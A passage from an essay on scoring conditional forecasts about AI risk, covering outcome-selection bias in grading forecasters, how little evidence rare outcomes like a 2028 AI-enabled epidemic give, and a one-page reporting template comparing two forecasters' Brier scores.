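If a serious AI incident happens, people will go back to see who predicted it. Identifying good forecasters this way rewards exaggeration.

Suppose an alarmist gave a forecast of 95% for each of Nora's sixteen fired conditions. Over all sixteen, the alarmist's average Brier score is 0.28, worse than Nora's 0.22. Over the eleven cases where Y happened, the alarmist scores 0.0025 and Nora 0.09. A journalist who looked only at those eleven would conclude that Nora had been too timid.

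*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the same effect with 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster knows everything that can be known about each observation in advance. An "extremist" has the same information but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, a large error when most observations lie between −2 and 2. Over all the observations, the average squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of observations, the extremist scores better, with an average of 1.61 against 2.12.

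The same problem occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with unusually high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. They also cite Denrell and Fang, who found that the economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who best predicted extreme results tended to be worse forecasters overall.

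The selection doesn't have to be complete to do damage. Imagine that reporters revisit every forecast that an incident followed, but only one in five of those that nothing followed. A forecaster who believes q is 50% and wants to look good in the press should report

(0.50 × 1) ÷ (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.2) = 0.83

The consequences can include criminal prosecution as well as damage to a forecaster's reputation. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were cleared only in 2015.

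Scoring q only when X fires doesn't have the same flaw, even though it also drops some cases, because q is a claim only about the cases where X fires. The scorer keeps all of those cases, whether or not Y followed, and a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a q higher or lower than they believe. This holds only if X was fixed in advance. If someone waits for an incident and then decides that a score of 79% on E was close enough to a pass, they have selected the case by its outcome.

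The same reasoning shows that p should be scored whenever X has been settled, whether or not it occurred. If p counted only when X occurred, forecasters would do best to always report 100%. One of Lerch and colleagues' remedies is a scoring rule that rescales the forecast within the region of interest, which corresponds to scoring q alone. Another also scores the probability of landing in that region, as the log score does when it splits into parts for p and q. In their simulation, both rules again ranked the well-informed forecaster first.

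When few or no conditions occur, a rule that also scores the probability of each condition favours whoever gave the lower probabilities, even if the higher ones were right. Suppose ten independent conditions each have a 5% chance of occurring, and a sceptic gives each one 1%. There is about a 60% chance that none occurs, in which case the sceptic gets a better score for these probabilities than someone who said 5%. A short run of unfired conditions is therefore weak evidence that the sceptic was right.

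### When a condition fires and still teaches little

Once the condition occurs, q can be scored, but if the outcome is very rare, one score gives almost no evidence of q's accuracy. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the source of the 1.25% figure mentioned earlier, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3% with no condition and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

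The typical participant did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The condition specified results in the first quarter of 2026, so a strict scorer might want a test from that quarter, but AI had clearly already reached the required level.

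That is enough to grade the timing. Someone whose median date was the end of 2030 was off by more than five and a half years and would get a penalty of about 2.8 years under the rule for medians described earlier. This is only one event, and a group that shares a mistaken view will miss it together. But there is other evidence of the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%.

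Grading the 1.5% is another matter. Suppose two people disagree about whether the annual risk is now 0.3% or 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower figure by a factor of

0.997 ÷ 0.985 = 1.012

If they began with even odds, a quiet 2028 would move them from 50% confidence in the lower figure to 50.3%. To favour it by 20 to 1 would take

ln 20 ÷ ln 1.012 = about 250 quiet years

The exact answer is 247 years if the risk stays the same throughout, which nobody believes. An epidemic would be much more informative than a quiet year. It would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, enough to cancel out about 133 quiet years, but both figures imply that there will almost certainly not be one in 2028.

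In the running example, by comparison, q is 50% and r is 10%. Each pass on E without an incident would favour 10% over 50% by a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8, so six would give odds of more than 20 to 1. The number of outcomes needed depends on how far apart the competing forecasts are and how rare the outcome is, and it is worth working out before treating a fired condition as a test.

A good record on timing can't replace the missing scores for conditional forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their views on long-term risks. So a forecaster's score for p is a poor reason to trust or dismiss their q for a catastrophe.

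A scorer could also check, without waiting for an epidemic, whether the surveyed experts changed their minds. They said 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, so their forecast should now be close to 1.5% unless they have learned something else. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which they began planning only after o3's result, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was broader. But that survey had a different panel, whose members may never have accepted the 1.5%, so someone would have to ask the original 46 experts again to find out whether they changed their minds.

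Forecasters can also make a rare outcome easier to grade by adding a nearer one, such as the result of a laboratory trial like Active Site's. They could record both in a ledger as separate conditionals with the same X, as long as nobody treats success on the nearer outcome as proof of the rare one.

### A reporting template

The template below fits on one page, and the entries are for Nora and Theo.

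| Entry | Nora | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals published | 20, on 20 distinct conditions | 20, on 20 distinct conditions |
| Fired: with Y / without Y | 11 / 5 | 1 / 1 |
| Not fired: with Y / without Y | 1 / 1 | 3 / 11 |
| Pending / uncheckable | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Void rate | 10% | 70% |
| Brier score for q, fired conditions only | 0.22 from 16 cases (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32) | 0.34 from 2 cases (0.05 to 0.63) |
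| Brier score for p | 0.11 from 18 cases | 0.12 from 16 cases |
| Brier score for r | 0.34 from 2 cases | 0.17 from 14 cases |
| Comparison on shared questions | None available | None available |
| Substitute credit, such as peer scores | None | None |
| Outcomes needed to favour q over r by 20 to 1 | 3 in a row with Y | 3 in a row with Y |

Substitute credit has its own row so that nobody averages it into the Brier scores. The last row would show "about 250 years" for the wrong side of the epidemic question, so readers would know not to wait for a verdict. For Theo, that row shows that a few more fired conditions could be very informative.

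A one-line report should still include the number of cases, as in "Theo: 0.34 on the 2 of 20 conditions that fired; 14 void, 2 pending, 2 uncheckable; 0.12 for predicting which would fire."
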